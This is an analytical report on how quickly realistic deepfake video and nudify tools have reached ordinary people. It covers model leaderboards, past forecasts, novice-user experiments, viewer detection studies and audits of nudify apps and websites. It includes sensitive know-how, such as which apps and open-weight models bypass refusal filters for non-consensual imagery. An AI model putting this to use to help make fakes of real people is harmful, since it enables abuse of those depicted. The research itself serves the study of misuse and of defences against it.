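| Mass use | Same weekend; Reuters | By September 2020, 5 months later, with preset clips; Holmes | Autumn 2025, within weeks; *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |

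### The leading tools in December 2026

Arena (2026), a site where visitors choose between two models' answers to the same request, had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models by 1 December. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with a rating of 1,541, ahead of two older versions of the same model and Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 followed, tied at 1,487.

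The leading video models change quickly. Kling 4.0 opened to all users on 15 October, and Google's model took the lead on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. The original Sora, which set the standard in early 2024, ranks 48th.

The best open-weight model, MiniMax H3, ranks eleventh with a score of 1,456. Arena's description of this as 95% of the leader's score means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the ratings work like chess ratings, the 85-point gap between MiniMax and Google's leading model means that voters would prefer Google's clip about 62% of the time. A person who wants one usable clip could generate two with MiniMax and pick the better one.

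The gap may be even smaller for making video from a photograph, the task that matters most here. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put MiniMax H3 at 1,184, within the margin of error of the leader, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, at 1,191. Two newer open-weight models, Hyperflow H3 in *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* and Pika H3 Flex in *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, come close to MiniMax H3. Their names suggest that other companies built them on it.

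*中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), from the technology outlet 快科技, reported the October results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese test that scores models on turning pictures into video. MiniMax H3 scored 71.46, above Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash at 67.38 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 at 64.63. But Google's and ByteDance's models ran into their own limits on real people, clip length or content, and the testers gave zero for every task that produced no video.

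This scoring method is unfair to companies that refuse to fake real people when it is used to measure picture quality, but it is quite sensible for someone who wants such a fake, since a refusal leaves them with nothing.

### How dating goes wrong

Zao's date is probably the one people misuse most. Face-swapping reached phones in August 2019, but without the specialist's freedom to use it on anything. Zao could only put its user into scenes from hundreds of films and television shows. Reface limited users to gifs or ten-second clips, and its chief executive, Roman Mogylnyi, told Holmes that they were getting about a tenth of what the technology could do. FakeApp had no such limits.

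Tools also become available before they produce good results. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), which describes the program of that name, calls the original Reddit method's results poor. The program appeared in 2018 as an offshoot of the same public code, according to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), and serious hobbyists adopted it.

*Deepfake apps are here and we can't let them run amok* (Schick and Ajder, 2023) uses the satirical show *Sassy Justice* to illustrate what a realistic deepfake required while the apps' output was still not very realistic. Matt Stone and Trey Parker employed 20 deepfake makers and effects specialists for the show, and by their account the first 15-minute video cost millions of dollars.

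The copy of their article on Schick's website is dated March 2023, but the text treats August 2020 as recent and describes the apps as they were then. A reader who relied on the page date would conclude that convincing fakes needed experts until 2023, which is roughly right, but the article is not evidence for it.

Tools can also disappear soon after press coverage. DeepNude, which made still images, not video, had more than 500,000 downloads when its developer withdrew it within 24 hours of the first press report, according to *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*. A website that put anyone's photograph into pornographic videos went offline a day after MIT Technology Review exposed it. It had drawn an estimated 6.7 million visitors the previous month, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*.

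Sora's app closed in April 2026. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) suggested in November that OpenAI might revive it, but this is unconfirmed. The date of the "first phone app" therefore doesn't show whether anyone can use that app today. Code lasts longer than apps. The deepfake code stayed public after Reddit and other sites removed the deepfake communities in early 2018, and users had copied the December 2017 repository 1,006 times by January 2025.

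### Scoring the forecasts

In 2019 two law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, wrote that "deep-fake technology will diffuse and democratize rapidly". Within months, Zao showed that they were right about diffusion. Schulz quoted them a year later and called them prescient.

They had also written that the ability to make persuasive fakes would not stay with experts. That took longer. The phone fakes of 2020 were unconvincing, and a stranger could not make a lifelike clip from a single photograph until around 2025. They gave no timescale for "rapidly," so that claim can't be proved wrong, and six years may count as rapid in a law review but slow for phone technology.

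Schulz made a bolder forecast in April 2020, expecting at least as much progress in the next two years as in the previous two. He was right about the direction but about three years early. The failed Zelensky fake of March 2022 showed that convincing fakes still required specialists.

In January 2018, FakeApp's maker told reporters that he hoped to streamline the program within weeks and eventually let users swap a face into any video at the press of a button. Another company released a one-button face swap 19 months later, but it worked only with that company's clips.

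Hao Li's estimate is the most instructive of the failed ones. Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had made a fake Putin for a conference at MIT. He told CNBC that "perfectly real" fakes were six to twelve months away. USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019) dates the interview to 20 September 2019. According to WBUR (2019), he had earlier expected such fakes to take two to three years.

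Li's deadline was September 2020. *Sassy Justice* shows what good fakes cost at about that time, and *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* found three years later that examiners rejected every novice's video. Li was perhaps a few years off if he meant the best work of specialists, and about five years off if he meant everyday internet users, as Futurism understood him.

Li told CNBC why he had shortened his estimate, and Business Insider reported that Zao's success was one reason. He was impressed that Zao produced a smooth result from one photograph, but its developers had chosen the scenes in advance. Li, though an expert, made the mistake the dating rule is meant to prevent when he took an easy, limited version of a capability as a sign that the full version was close.

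Another forecast, that 90% of online content will be synthetic by 2026, comes due this month. Its usual source is a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol attributed the figure to experts, referred to a 2020 book by Schick, and hedged with "as much as" and "may be". People who repeat the figure tend to drop the hedges. It is an estimate, not based on any count, and nobody can check it now because "online content" could mean web pages, posts, pictures or hours of film.

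By a rough calculation, the 90% figure is ambitious for video alone. At its peak Sora's app had about a million daily users, and free users could make about five ten-second clips a day. If every user had made five clips, the total would have been some 14,000 hours of footage a day. That is about 2% of what is uploaded to YouTube, which has for years reported more than 500 hours a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Sora had rivals, which have grown since, but they would need to produce hundreds of times as much footage as Sora to reach 90%.

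### The adaptation buffer

If capabilities spread with a delay, people can use that time to prepare for misuse. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this limited period an adaptation buffer. During it, people already know what bad actors will soon be able to do.

She starts from the falling cost of matching any given level of AI performance. Controls on the frontier, where costs keep rising, can concentrate on a few large computing clusters, but controls on a fixed capability have to cover more people and smaller machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that actual nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get; a trained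 model has no such ingredient.

Toner would use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it, instead of trying to hold it back forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation, as a complement to measures that modify what AI systems can do. Toner adds that developers can lengthen that time by keeping a new capability private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting it earlier. She admits that it may still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public.

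Toner writes about cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and her idea is difficult to extend to video in one respect. She aims to prevent a few enormous attacks, whereas fabricated video does most of its damage in many small cases, so defences that stop only half of them would still be useful.

Zao came out 21 months after the first Reddit fakes. Of the dated measures that Schulz lists, only Virginia's came in that time, when the state extended its law on intimate images to cover deepfakes in February 2019, six months before Zao. After Zao, California gave victims of deepfake pornography a right to sue in October 2019, Facebook announced rules on AI-made deceptive video in January 2020, and Twitter followed a month later.

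App developers were also late with safeguards. When Reface reached 42 million downloads, it had a nudity filter but was still building a watermark. In 2019, Li and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, were developing a detection method on the assumption that fakes would soon look perfect, but Futurism noted that it was not yet clear what the method would be.

Some responses were fast. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, blocked shared Zao footage within days. But the block came only after people had started sharing the footage, and it depended on one company controlling the channel.

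In the 19 months between Sora's preview and its phone app, AI companies built safeguards mostly into their own products. The refusals that lowered Google's and ByteDance's scores on the SuperCLUE test are an example. Defences for everyone else, such as the detectors that Leotta and colleagues tested, improved less.

Whether the delays are shortening depends on the starting point. Measured from the first research paper, face-swapping and lip-syncing took more than a decade to reach ordinary people, while scene generation took under two years. Measured from the first fakes that caught the public's attention, the delay barely changed, from 21 months to 19. The second comparison seems fairer, because text-to-video research is also older than Sora, its most famous preview. Three capabilities are too few for either comparison to support much of a trend.

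The delay between closed and open-weight models gives clearer evidence. In Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking of June 2026, the best open-weight model with sound scored 976 against 1,211 for the leader, so voters would have preferred the leader's clip about four times in five. The open-weight model also trailed closed models that had come out six months before. MiniMax released H3 in July, and by August it was as good at animating a picture as Seedance 2.0, a closed model from March, so the delay for that task had fallen to about four months.

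The gap closed because of one company's decision. It will open again if MiniMax keeps its next model private, although nobody can withdraw H3.

Video companies mostly skip the initial private period that Toner assumes for new capabilities. Anyone can buy a clip from the highest-rated model on Arena, at a median cost of $0.70. There is hardly any buffer for uses that Google permits. For uses it refuses, such as a sexual clip of a classmate, the buffer lasts until an open-weight model of similar quality appears and someone builds a simple upload tool around it. Virginia's legislature, the quickest in Schulz's account, took 15 months to act after the Reddit forum opened.

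That leaves earlier warning as the more promising way to gain time, but the forecasts above are a poor basis for it. Toner praises trials in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The equivalent for fabricated video is to give untrained people the tools and see what they can make.

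## Testing whether a novice can make a convincing fake

In *Can Deepfakes be created on a whim?* (2023), Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues at New York University gave students two hours to make a man called Kevin appear to say "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". Kevin was a member of the research team, not a public figure. A longer version of the paper is titled *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*

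Participants received three videos of Kevin, each about an hour long, and a six-second clip of another researcher speaking the sentence. They had to fake both Kevin's face and his voice. The researchers counted a fake as complete if a participant had used tools to make both parts and joined them, however poor the result.

In the first round, participants could use any tool they could find. Of the 39 participants, nine (23.1%) made a complete fake, six made only the picture, four made only the voice, and 20 (51.3%) made neither. The researchers then invited the same people back and gave them two research programs, one for cloning a voice and one for lip-syncing, with short tutorials. Both programs ran in a browser on Google's computers, so nobody needed a powerful machine. Of the 29 people who returned, 17 (58.6%) made a complete fake, nine made only the voice, and three made neither.

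The two programs date from 2019 and 2020, so these percentages describe an earlier generation of tools. The percentages are still useful because the researchers counted the people who failed, which demonstrations by journalists and companies don't do.

### Finding a tool and getting it to run

Giving participants a tool helped much more with the voice than with the picture. The share who produced a fake voice rose from 13 of 39 to 26 of 29, while the share who produced a fake picture rose only from 15 of 39 to 17 of 29. Knowing which program to use apparently solved most of the voice problem. But 12 of the 29 still had no video after two hours, although they knew which program to use and had a tutorial for it. Nine of those 12 had finished the voice and may have run out of time, because the lip-syncing program needed the voice recording first.

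Participants most often asked for help with debugging, meaning finding out why a program would not run. Anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask a researcher, who would suggest a direction but not fix the problem. In the first round, half of the 28 requests were about debugging and only four were about identifying a tool. In the second round, ten of 15 requests were about debugging, and some of the faults disappeared when participants switched from Safari to Chrome.

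Mehta and colleagues nevertheless rank finding the right tool as the main challenge, ahead of debugging. They may be right, because people who pick an unsuitable program often don't know it and have no reason to ask. Only five of the 15 videos in the first round came from phone apps, the easiest option. Seven came from open-source programs, including five from a single program that animates a photograph.

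People can easily find a video generator through an app store or a search engine, and if it has an upload button, they have nothing to debug. Today's tools have therefore removed most of what stopped these participants, though that alone doesn't show that a novice's video will look real.

### How much the 2023 results can bear

Five examiners, aged 20 to 29, judged every finished fake to be fake, but with the sound off, all five found the second-round videos realistic and free of distortion. They objected that the voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin's and that the lips were slightly out of time in places, which they noticed only when they looked very carefully. They also heard the speaker announce that the video was a deepfake. The paper describes no genuine recordings of Kevin for comparison, so an examiner who called everything fake would have got a perfect score.

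The abstract says that detection software classified 80% of the fakes as fake, but the table inside the paper lists only eight of the 15 first-round videos (53.3%) as fake, with four (26.7%) as "suspicious" and three (20%) as not detected. In the second round the software rated every video suspicious, but the scores from its component detectors varied widely. On a scale where 100 means fake, one detector scored the videos at 95 to 99 and two others scored them between 17 and 32.

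The table of facial distortions is harder to interpret. It lists 69.23% of videos as having an undistorted mouth, but its percentages fit a total of 39, the number of participants, rather than 15, the number of videos. If the researchers counted people who made no video as having no distortion, 12 of the 15 videos had a distorted mouth.

Not all the participants were strictly novices. Eleven of the 39 had taken at least one machine-learning course, and the rest had taken some programming or visual-effects course. The recruitment email mentioned deepfakes, so it probably attracted people who were interested in them. The paper reports how many participants had each background but not how many in each group succeeded, which would have been the best evidence of how much skill mattered.

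Several other conditions made the task easier than it would be outside a study. Kevin faced the camera throughout his three hours of footage, researchers were available to help, and participants earned a $10 bonus for completing a fake. Few private people have three hours of suitable footage online, so although Kevin was unknown, his source material was more like a lecturer's or a YouTuber's. However, many participants thought they could have finished with more time, and a determined abuser could spend more than two hours.

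Dropout and practice may also explain some of the improvement between rounds. Ten people did not come back, and they may have been the least successful. Even if all ten had returned and failed, the success rate would have been 44% (17 of 39), still nearly double the first-round figure. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone in the second round had already spent two hours on the same task. The samples are also small; by the usual statistical formula, the 58.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 74%.

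### Whether viewers can still tell

In Fortune (2025), a deepfake researcher wrote that consumer tools "have pushed the technical barrier almost to zero". That claim is about both effort and results, and much recent research addresses the results. In these experiments, viewers watch a mix of clips and label each one real or generated. When half the clips are real, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Two recent papers tested older fakes, so neither is evidence about the generators of 2025 or 2026. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 70 clips to 1,901 undergraduates, who were right 63% of the time and caught half of the fakes. The fakes were face swaps from a collection built for a detection contest and described in a 2020 paper. For *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) recruited their viewers and made their clips in 2023.

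Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, paired clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with real footage on the same topics. The clips were silent and showed everyday scenes, such as people cooking. Viewers did only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. On average, they had predicted their own scores accurately but wrongly expected to beat most other people.

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) made the conditions more like those on social media. They compressed the clips repeatedly, as platforms do when people repost them, and cropped or changed the speed of some. Twelve of their 22 clips were fake, so a viewer who called everything fake would have scored 54.5%. The viewers scored 54.7%, and the 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the undergraduates.

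Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared ways of generating video clips. Viewers recognised only 43% of clips made from a text description as fake, but 79% of those made from a still picture. This matters because someone faking a particular person usually starts from a photograph. The difference may not last, though. The text clips came from Veo 3, a leading commercial model, and the picture clips from LTX Video, an open-weight one, so the models may explain the gap better than the methods do.

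Two other tests gave slightly higher scores. The consumer organisation Which? announced in 2026 that 70% of people had misjudged at least one of the three clips they saw. Someone guessing would do so 87.5% of the time. The published breakdown implies that about 64% of individual judgments were correct. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers were right 76% of the time, although each judged only four clips.

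| Experiment | Viewers | Clips per viewer | Judgments correct | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18 | 62.5% | about 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | 225 | 22 | 54.7% | 44.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36 | 60% | about 57% |
| Which? | 514 | 3 | about 64% | not published |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 4 | 76% | 72% |

Viewers who know some clips are fake and are looking for flaws miss between a quarter and slightly more than half of the fakes. They would probably miss more while scrolling through a feed.

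In most of these experiments, viewers judge whether a clip is AI-generated. A test of impersonation should have them judge whether it shows the person it claims to show. Viewers did this in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) and accepted 26.7% of the manipulated clips. The voice can also give an impersonator away, as it did for Kevin's imitators. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of fake audio without video, listeners were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15.

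None of this directly measures what novices can do. Xue and colleagues screened their generated clips for realism. Sarfraz and colleagues used clips made by five designers, who kept the best of several attempts. A beginner can also discard bad attempts, but only if they can recognise them.

### Fakes made by students

Two newer studies come closer, because amateurs made the fakes. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, in which an undergraduate with no special training or equipment used publicly available tools to make the most convincing fakes of Irish politicians he could. Between 76% and 78% of the 443 viewers correctly identified the invented story, but 33% also called a true story fake. About 14% of viewers falsely remembered the invented event after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% did when he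 had used a paid service. The paid tool evidently made up for some of his inexperience. Viewers could also reject a story because it was implausible, without noticing anything wrong with the video.

In a Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed each of 632 Americans one short video about an invented ballot measure. Students had made the fake versions with public tools. Viewers learned that their video might be fake only after watching it and rating the speaker. Of those who had seen a fake, 58.7% thought it was real and 16.4% identified it as a deepfake. The rest were unsure, so TechBuzz News (2026) overstated the result when it reported an "84% chance you would believe it".

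Viewers answered "deepfake" 19.3% of the time across real and fake videos, but only 16.4% of the time when they saw a fake. They must therefore have given that answer more often for real videos, about 22% of the time if the groups were of equal size. The fakes drew slightly less suspicion than the genuine videos, and in a much fairer test than the one Kevin's passed.

According to TechBuzz News, the team made the fakes by having two researchers record the same script, then using software to replace one person's face and voice with the other's. The work took a weekend on an old student laptop, with open-source and low-cost programs. Brandon Amacher, who directs the laboratory, concluded that the capability is "available to anyone".

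That claim goes further than the evidence. The makers worked in a university laboratory that studies emerging technology, and both people in the videos cooperated. Amacher and colleagues did not count how many students could have made a convincing fake, or how many attempts failed. Both studies show that some amateurs can make a fake that deceives many viewers, but estimating a success rate like the one from New York requires more makers.

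### A repeat for today's tools

The new test should recruit adults of all ages from the general population and exclude anyone who has studied machine learning or made more than a joke clip with a phone app. Two groups of 150 would be enough to give each a margin of error of about eight percentage points. One group would have to find its own tool, and the other would receive a current one with its ordinary instructions. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random rather than invite the same people back, so that they can separate the effect of being given a tool from the effect of practice. They should not help anyone during the session.

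A third group, of perhaps 50 experienced makers, would do the same task with the same limits. Comparing their success rate with the novices' would show how much skill still adds.

Several volunteers would serve as targets, each supplying one ordinary photograph and a short voice recording, which is roughly what a stranger could take from a private person's social media account. Each participant would make a video of one target saying a dull sentence that doesn't mention deepfakes, such as a change to a meeting time. The researchers should keep the two-hour limit so the results can be compared with 2023, but they should also record when each participant first had a complete clip.

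Some services will refuse the request, and the researchers should record refusals as a separate result. HeyGen, for example, requires the person depicted to verify a custom avatar, according to *Avatar V* (2026), the company's paper on its model. The volunteers depicted should not complete such checks, even though they have consented to the experiment, because a real target would not be there to do so. For each participant, the researchers would note whether the session ended with a complete clip, an unfinished clip, a refusal or the participant giving up, and whether a participant refused by one service finished the task with another.

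The quality test needs more than five examiners. Several hundred viewers should see the novices' final clips, including the bad ones, mixed with genuine recordings of the same volunteers saying similar sentences. The researchers should compress all the clips the way a messaging app would. Some viewers should get no warning, as in Utah, and some should be friends or relatives of the volunteers, who are much harder to fool than strangers.

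Researchers should report the difference between how often viewers believe the fakes and how often they believe the genuine clips. Suppose viewers believe 72% of the fakes. The makers have succeeded if viewers believe 75% of the genuine clips, the rate Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found for real videos, but the result is less impressive if they believe 95%.

A clip that fails this test could still cause harm. In a 2022 experiment described in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, viewers told in advance that a video was fake still rated the man in it as more likely to be guilty than viewers who had seen a neutral video.

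### What would show that the skill requirement has gone

Making this kind of clip would no longer require skill if three gaps had closed to within the margin of error: between novices and experienced makers in how many finish, between the two groups in how often viewers accept their clips, and between novices who were given a tool and novices who had to find one. In 2023 the last gap was about 35 percentage points, though practice explains an unknown part of it. A high completion rate would not be enough, because most participants in the second round of 2023 completed a fake but nobody believed the results.

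The gaps between novices and experts matter more than how often either group succeeds. If both finish only 40% of the time, the tools are unreliable, and more training would not help. If novices finish 95% of the time but viewers believe the experts' clips twice as often, the experts' remaining advantage is their skill at judging and improving a result.

Counting refusals as failures could make the success rate misleading. If services turned away 60 of 100 novices and the other 40 all made convincing clips, the success rate would be 40%, even though refusals, rather than lack of skill, stopped the other 60. Based on that rate alone, teaching people to spot fakes would seem the right response, but it might be more useful to stop the remaining services from accepting such requests.

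The test could not cover sexual fakes, the most common abuse, because researchers can't ethically ask participants to make them. Evidence about what a beginner can do with nudify tools therefore has to come from examining the services.

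## Counting the tools and their users

Counts of programs, apps and websites measure supply. Counts of downloads, visitors and requests come closer to use, though only indirectly.

### The 2019 baseline

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection software, made the first broad count in June and July 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84% more than the 7,964 the company had found in December 2018. Deeptrace classed 96% of the videos as pornographic, and all the people it identified in those were women.

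The 96% figure is probably somewhat too high. The team's software listed every video on the five largest sites devoted to pornographic deepfakes. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only channels that published little besides deepfakes. It therefore probably missed joke clips on ordinary channels. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* (2019), the researchers also largely skipped the dark web and rarely looked beyond the English-speaking internet. They could not see fakes that people sent each other privately.

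In 2019 there were few tools, and they were awkward to use. Most amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight public repositories, all versions of the Reddit user's original. Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and communities for makers. The 13 that disclosed their membership had 95,791 members in total, though an unknown number of people had joined more than one. IEEE Spectrum adds that most of the ready-made apps and services needed about 250 pictures of the target and that nobody checked the quality of their output.

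The census also casts doubt on the often-quoted figure of more than 500,000 downloads for DeepNude. Ajder and colleagues took their numbers from an advertisement for the sale of the business, which listed 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June 2019. The quoted downloads are very probably those visits, mislabeled. If so, DeepNude had fewer than a fifth as many users as the download figure suggests, and the user count itself came from a seller with a reason to inflate it.

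MrDeepFakes held about 43,000 videos in November 2023, nearly three times the 2019 total for all the sites Deeptrace searched. This gives a minimum for growth but not a rate, because one site's total doesn't show how many videos the others held. The number of people depicted was much smaller than the number of videos. Indicator's research library *Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery* records that researchers identified 3,803 individuals in the collection, and that each of the ten most targeted celebrities appeared in 400 to 900 videos.

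Counts of finished videos have become less informative since 2019, when someone who wanted a fake usually had to look for one that a hobbyist had posted. Someone who can make a clip on demand doesn't need to visit a public collection or add to it, so more recent research counts the tools for making fakes.

### Models that imitate one person

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports the largest such count. As of December 2024, one model-sharing site had 34,439 still-image models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times.

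The study's often-quoted figure of 96% depicting women describes a different, smaller set of models. The researchers took 15,349 adaptations of two popular image generators from two sites, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 of these imitated a real person, and that 2,008 of those imitated a woman. The larger set is probably similar. Most of its models have no gender tag, but 6,883 are tagged "female" and 99 "male", and 97 of the 100 most downloaded depict a woman.

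The 15 million downloads average 433 per model, but the top 100 models, about 0.3% of the total, account for almost 10% of downloads. The download count probably overstates the number of people involved, because one person may download dozens of models, and understates the number of pictures, because one model can produce any number of them. Outsiders cannot estimate the size of either error.

It also doesn't show how many of the pictures were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but they have a reason to leave such tags off because the site prohibits showing real people in a suggestive context. In the hand-checked set, 257 of the 2,083 models had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the person depicted works in pornography.

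The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Thousands of amateurs made these models, but the timing of their uploads depended on one company's release. The monthly number jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator. By December, 44.3% of the Flux add-on models that the researchers examined on the site imitated a real person.

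Counts of complete programs are much smaller. Ding and Suresh put the number of "nudifying" programs that non-technical people could use at nearly 200 in April 2025. The two totals are compatible because one program can imitate anyone whose photograph the user has, while a "Celebrity" model usually imitates one person.

### Apps that do more than they advertise

The Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates technology companies, searched Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2026 for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It also tested apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. Its staff used pictures of AI-generated women to check whether each app would undress them or put their faces on nude bodies. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, lists 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Since 38 were in both, there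 were 64 different apps. The count included apps that would show a woman in a bikini but not naked.

The group's second search, in April, more closely resembled what a would-be user does. Using new accounts, its staff entered seven search terms in each store and tested the first ten results for each. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that 18 of the 46 different apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could undress a woman, which again included putting her in a bikini. About two in five of the apps in the top results therefore worked, but that figure applies only to those seven terms, not to the stores as a whole.

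Both searches relied mainly on words that someone with bad intentions might type. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) used only the harmless phrase "face swap". The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, collected 420 listings from the two stores and tested the 155 that let users supply photographs of both the face and the body. They tried four pairs of AI-generated pictures on each app, showing a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin.

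Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) put the face on a nude body in all four tests, 16 did so in some tests but not all, and 30 never did. In Apple's store, 80% of apps did so every time, compared with 59% in Google's. The researchers suggest that Google's explicit rule on AI-generated content may explain the difference. None of the store descriptions mentioned nudity, so a count of nudify tools based on their advertising will miss most of the apps that can do the same thing.

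The 70% figure covers a narrower set of apps than its use in other work suggests. Mai and colleagues cite it as a finding about "face swap services", but the researchers tested only store apps that accept two photographs. Of the 265 listings they left out, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 offered only the developer's own templates, and most of the others had disappeared or would not run. They also left out 21 apps that swapped faces only in video and 10 that worked only on live camera footage, so the audit did not test face-swapping in video, the feature most relevant to fabricated video. There is some indirect evidence, since 27 of the tested apps also advertised that they could animate a picture, and 17 of those failed all four tests.

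The researchers also counted an app once for each store that carried it, so the 109 are listings, not separate products. At least one of the apps they tested, the most popular, was in both stores.

Among the 16 apps that refused some pictures, eight failed only on a picture of someone with darker skin and three only on one of someone with lighter skin. The numbers are small, but they suggest some filters protect people unequally. Daffalla and colleagues found no significant link between an app's popularity and its safety. The result for Apple's store narrowly missed the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.06), so a larger sample might show a link.

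### Why 705 million became 483 million

The Tech Transparency Project also published download totals from AppMagic, an analytics firm. People had downloaded the January apps 705 million times and the April apps 483 million times. The April total was almost a third lower, but that alone doesn't mean use fell over those three months.

Both figures are lifetime totals, which can only rise for a fixed list of apps, so the drop must come from a change in the list. January's list contained 64 apps, and April's contained between 20 and 38, depending on how many were in both stores. Apple and Google had also removed dozens of the January apps between the two counts. Lifetime revenue rose from $117 million to $122 million, even though the later list was shorter.

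Neither total is a count of abusers. The April search turned up Reface, a face-swapping app that became popular in 2020. Daffalla and colleagues list it with more than 100 million installs on Android phones alone. Tech Transparency Project did not test it in April, because it had no free features, but noted its templates of women in bikinis. A lawyer for the developer replied that Google had investigated the app and found it complied with the store's policies. If the total includes Reface, as the article implies, more than a fifth of the 483 million downloads were of an app that most people presumably installed for fun.

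Another app on the January list lets people see themselves in different clothes and has more than 10 million downloads. The Tech Transparency Project found that it could also show a woman naked from the waist up. Its developer acknowledged the fault and strengthened the filters on the Android version the same day. The total counts nearly everyone who downloaded the app before January 2026, including people who used it only to try on clothes and then deleted it.

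The January apps had earned about 17 cents per download. If paying customers typically spent $10, they accounted for fewer than 2% of downloads. Revenue doesn't measure abuse either, since many of the apps allow a few free attempts, but these figures are hard to reconcile with hundreds of millions of committed users.

The 705 million figure counts every time someone installed an app that, in January 2026, could undress a woman in a photograph, including installs from before the app had that feature.

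### Visitors to nudify sites

Websites pose a different problem because their visitors are more likely to know what the site is for. Three counts appear to show how the sites' audience has changed since 2023.

Santiago Lakatos's *A Revealing Picture* (2023), written for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reports that 34 AI nudifier services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. He was also the lead author of *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* for Indicator, a publication about online deception. That study covered 85 sites, reviewed by hand in 2025, which drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 sites, which averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026.

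| Count | Period | Sites | Visitors a month | Visitors per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, for Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 706,000 |
| Lakatos, for Indicator | 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | 218,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | 222,000 |

Going by the totals, the audience shrank by a quarter and then more than doubled within about a year, but much of that growth may come from counting more sites. Between the last two counts, the number of visitors rose by a factor of 2.17 and the number of sites by a factor of 2.13, so the average number of visitors per site rose by about 2%. The fall in the average after 2023 has a similar explanation if, as seems likely, the 34 services were among the largest. A longer list includes smaller sites, which raise the total and lower the average.

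The audience could have grown even though the average stayed flat. The total would hardly have moved if the institute had added only tiny sites to the earlier list, so either its list included large sites that the earlier one lacked or the old sites had grown. The largest site on the institute's list had more than 9 million visitors a month, about half the earlier total for all 85 sites.

Different definitions probably account for much of this. Both of Lakatos's counts covered services that sell fake nudes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also included face-swap sites, clothes changers and general picture and video editors that lacked safeguards, if its staff confirmed that they could produce sexual images. Some of the 40.1 million visitors therefore came for ordinary photo editing.

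Figures for the biggest sites on two of the lists support this reading. The ten largest in the institute's count had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the top nudify sites it tracks had just over 10 million visits in October 2025. If both figures described the same group of sites, real use would have had to increase fivefold in about two months. The institute's winter count overlapped with the scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into X, which people were using to undress women in photographs. That publicity may have added some visits, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

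The best evidence of a trend comes from following the same sites over time. Indicator found that visits to its ten sites rose 4% in six months, and described the traffic as steady. Individual sites fared very differently. One had 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its monthly average from the previous December to May. If it is one of the ten, the other nine together must have lost about half a million visits a month. The comparison also misses customers who moved to another site, a phone app or a bot.

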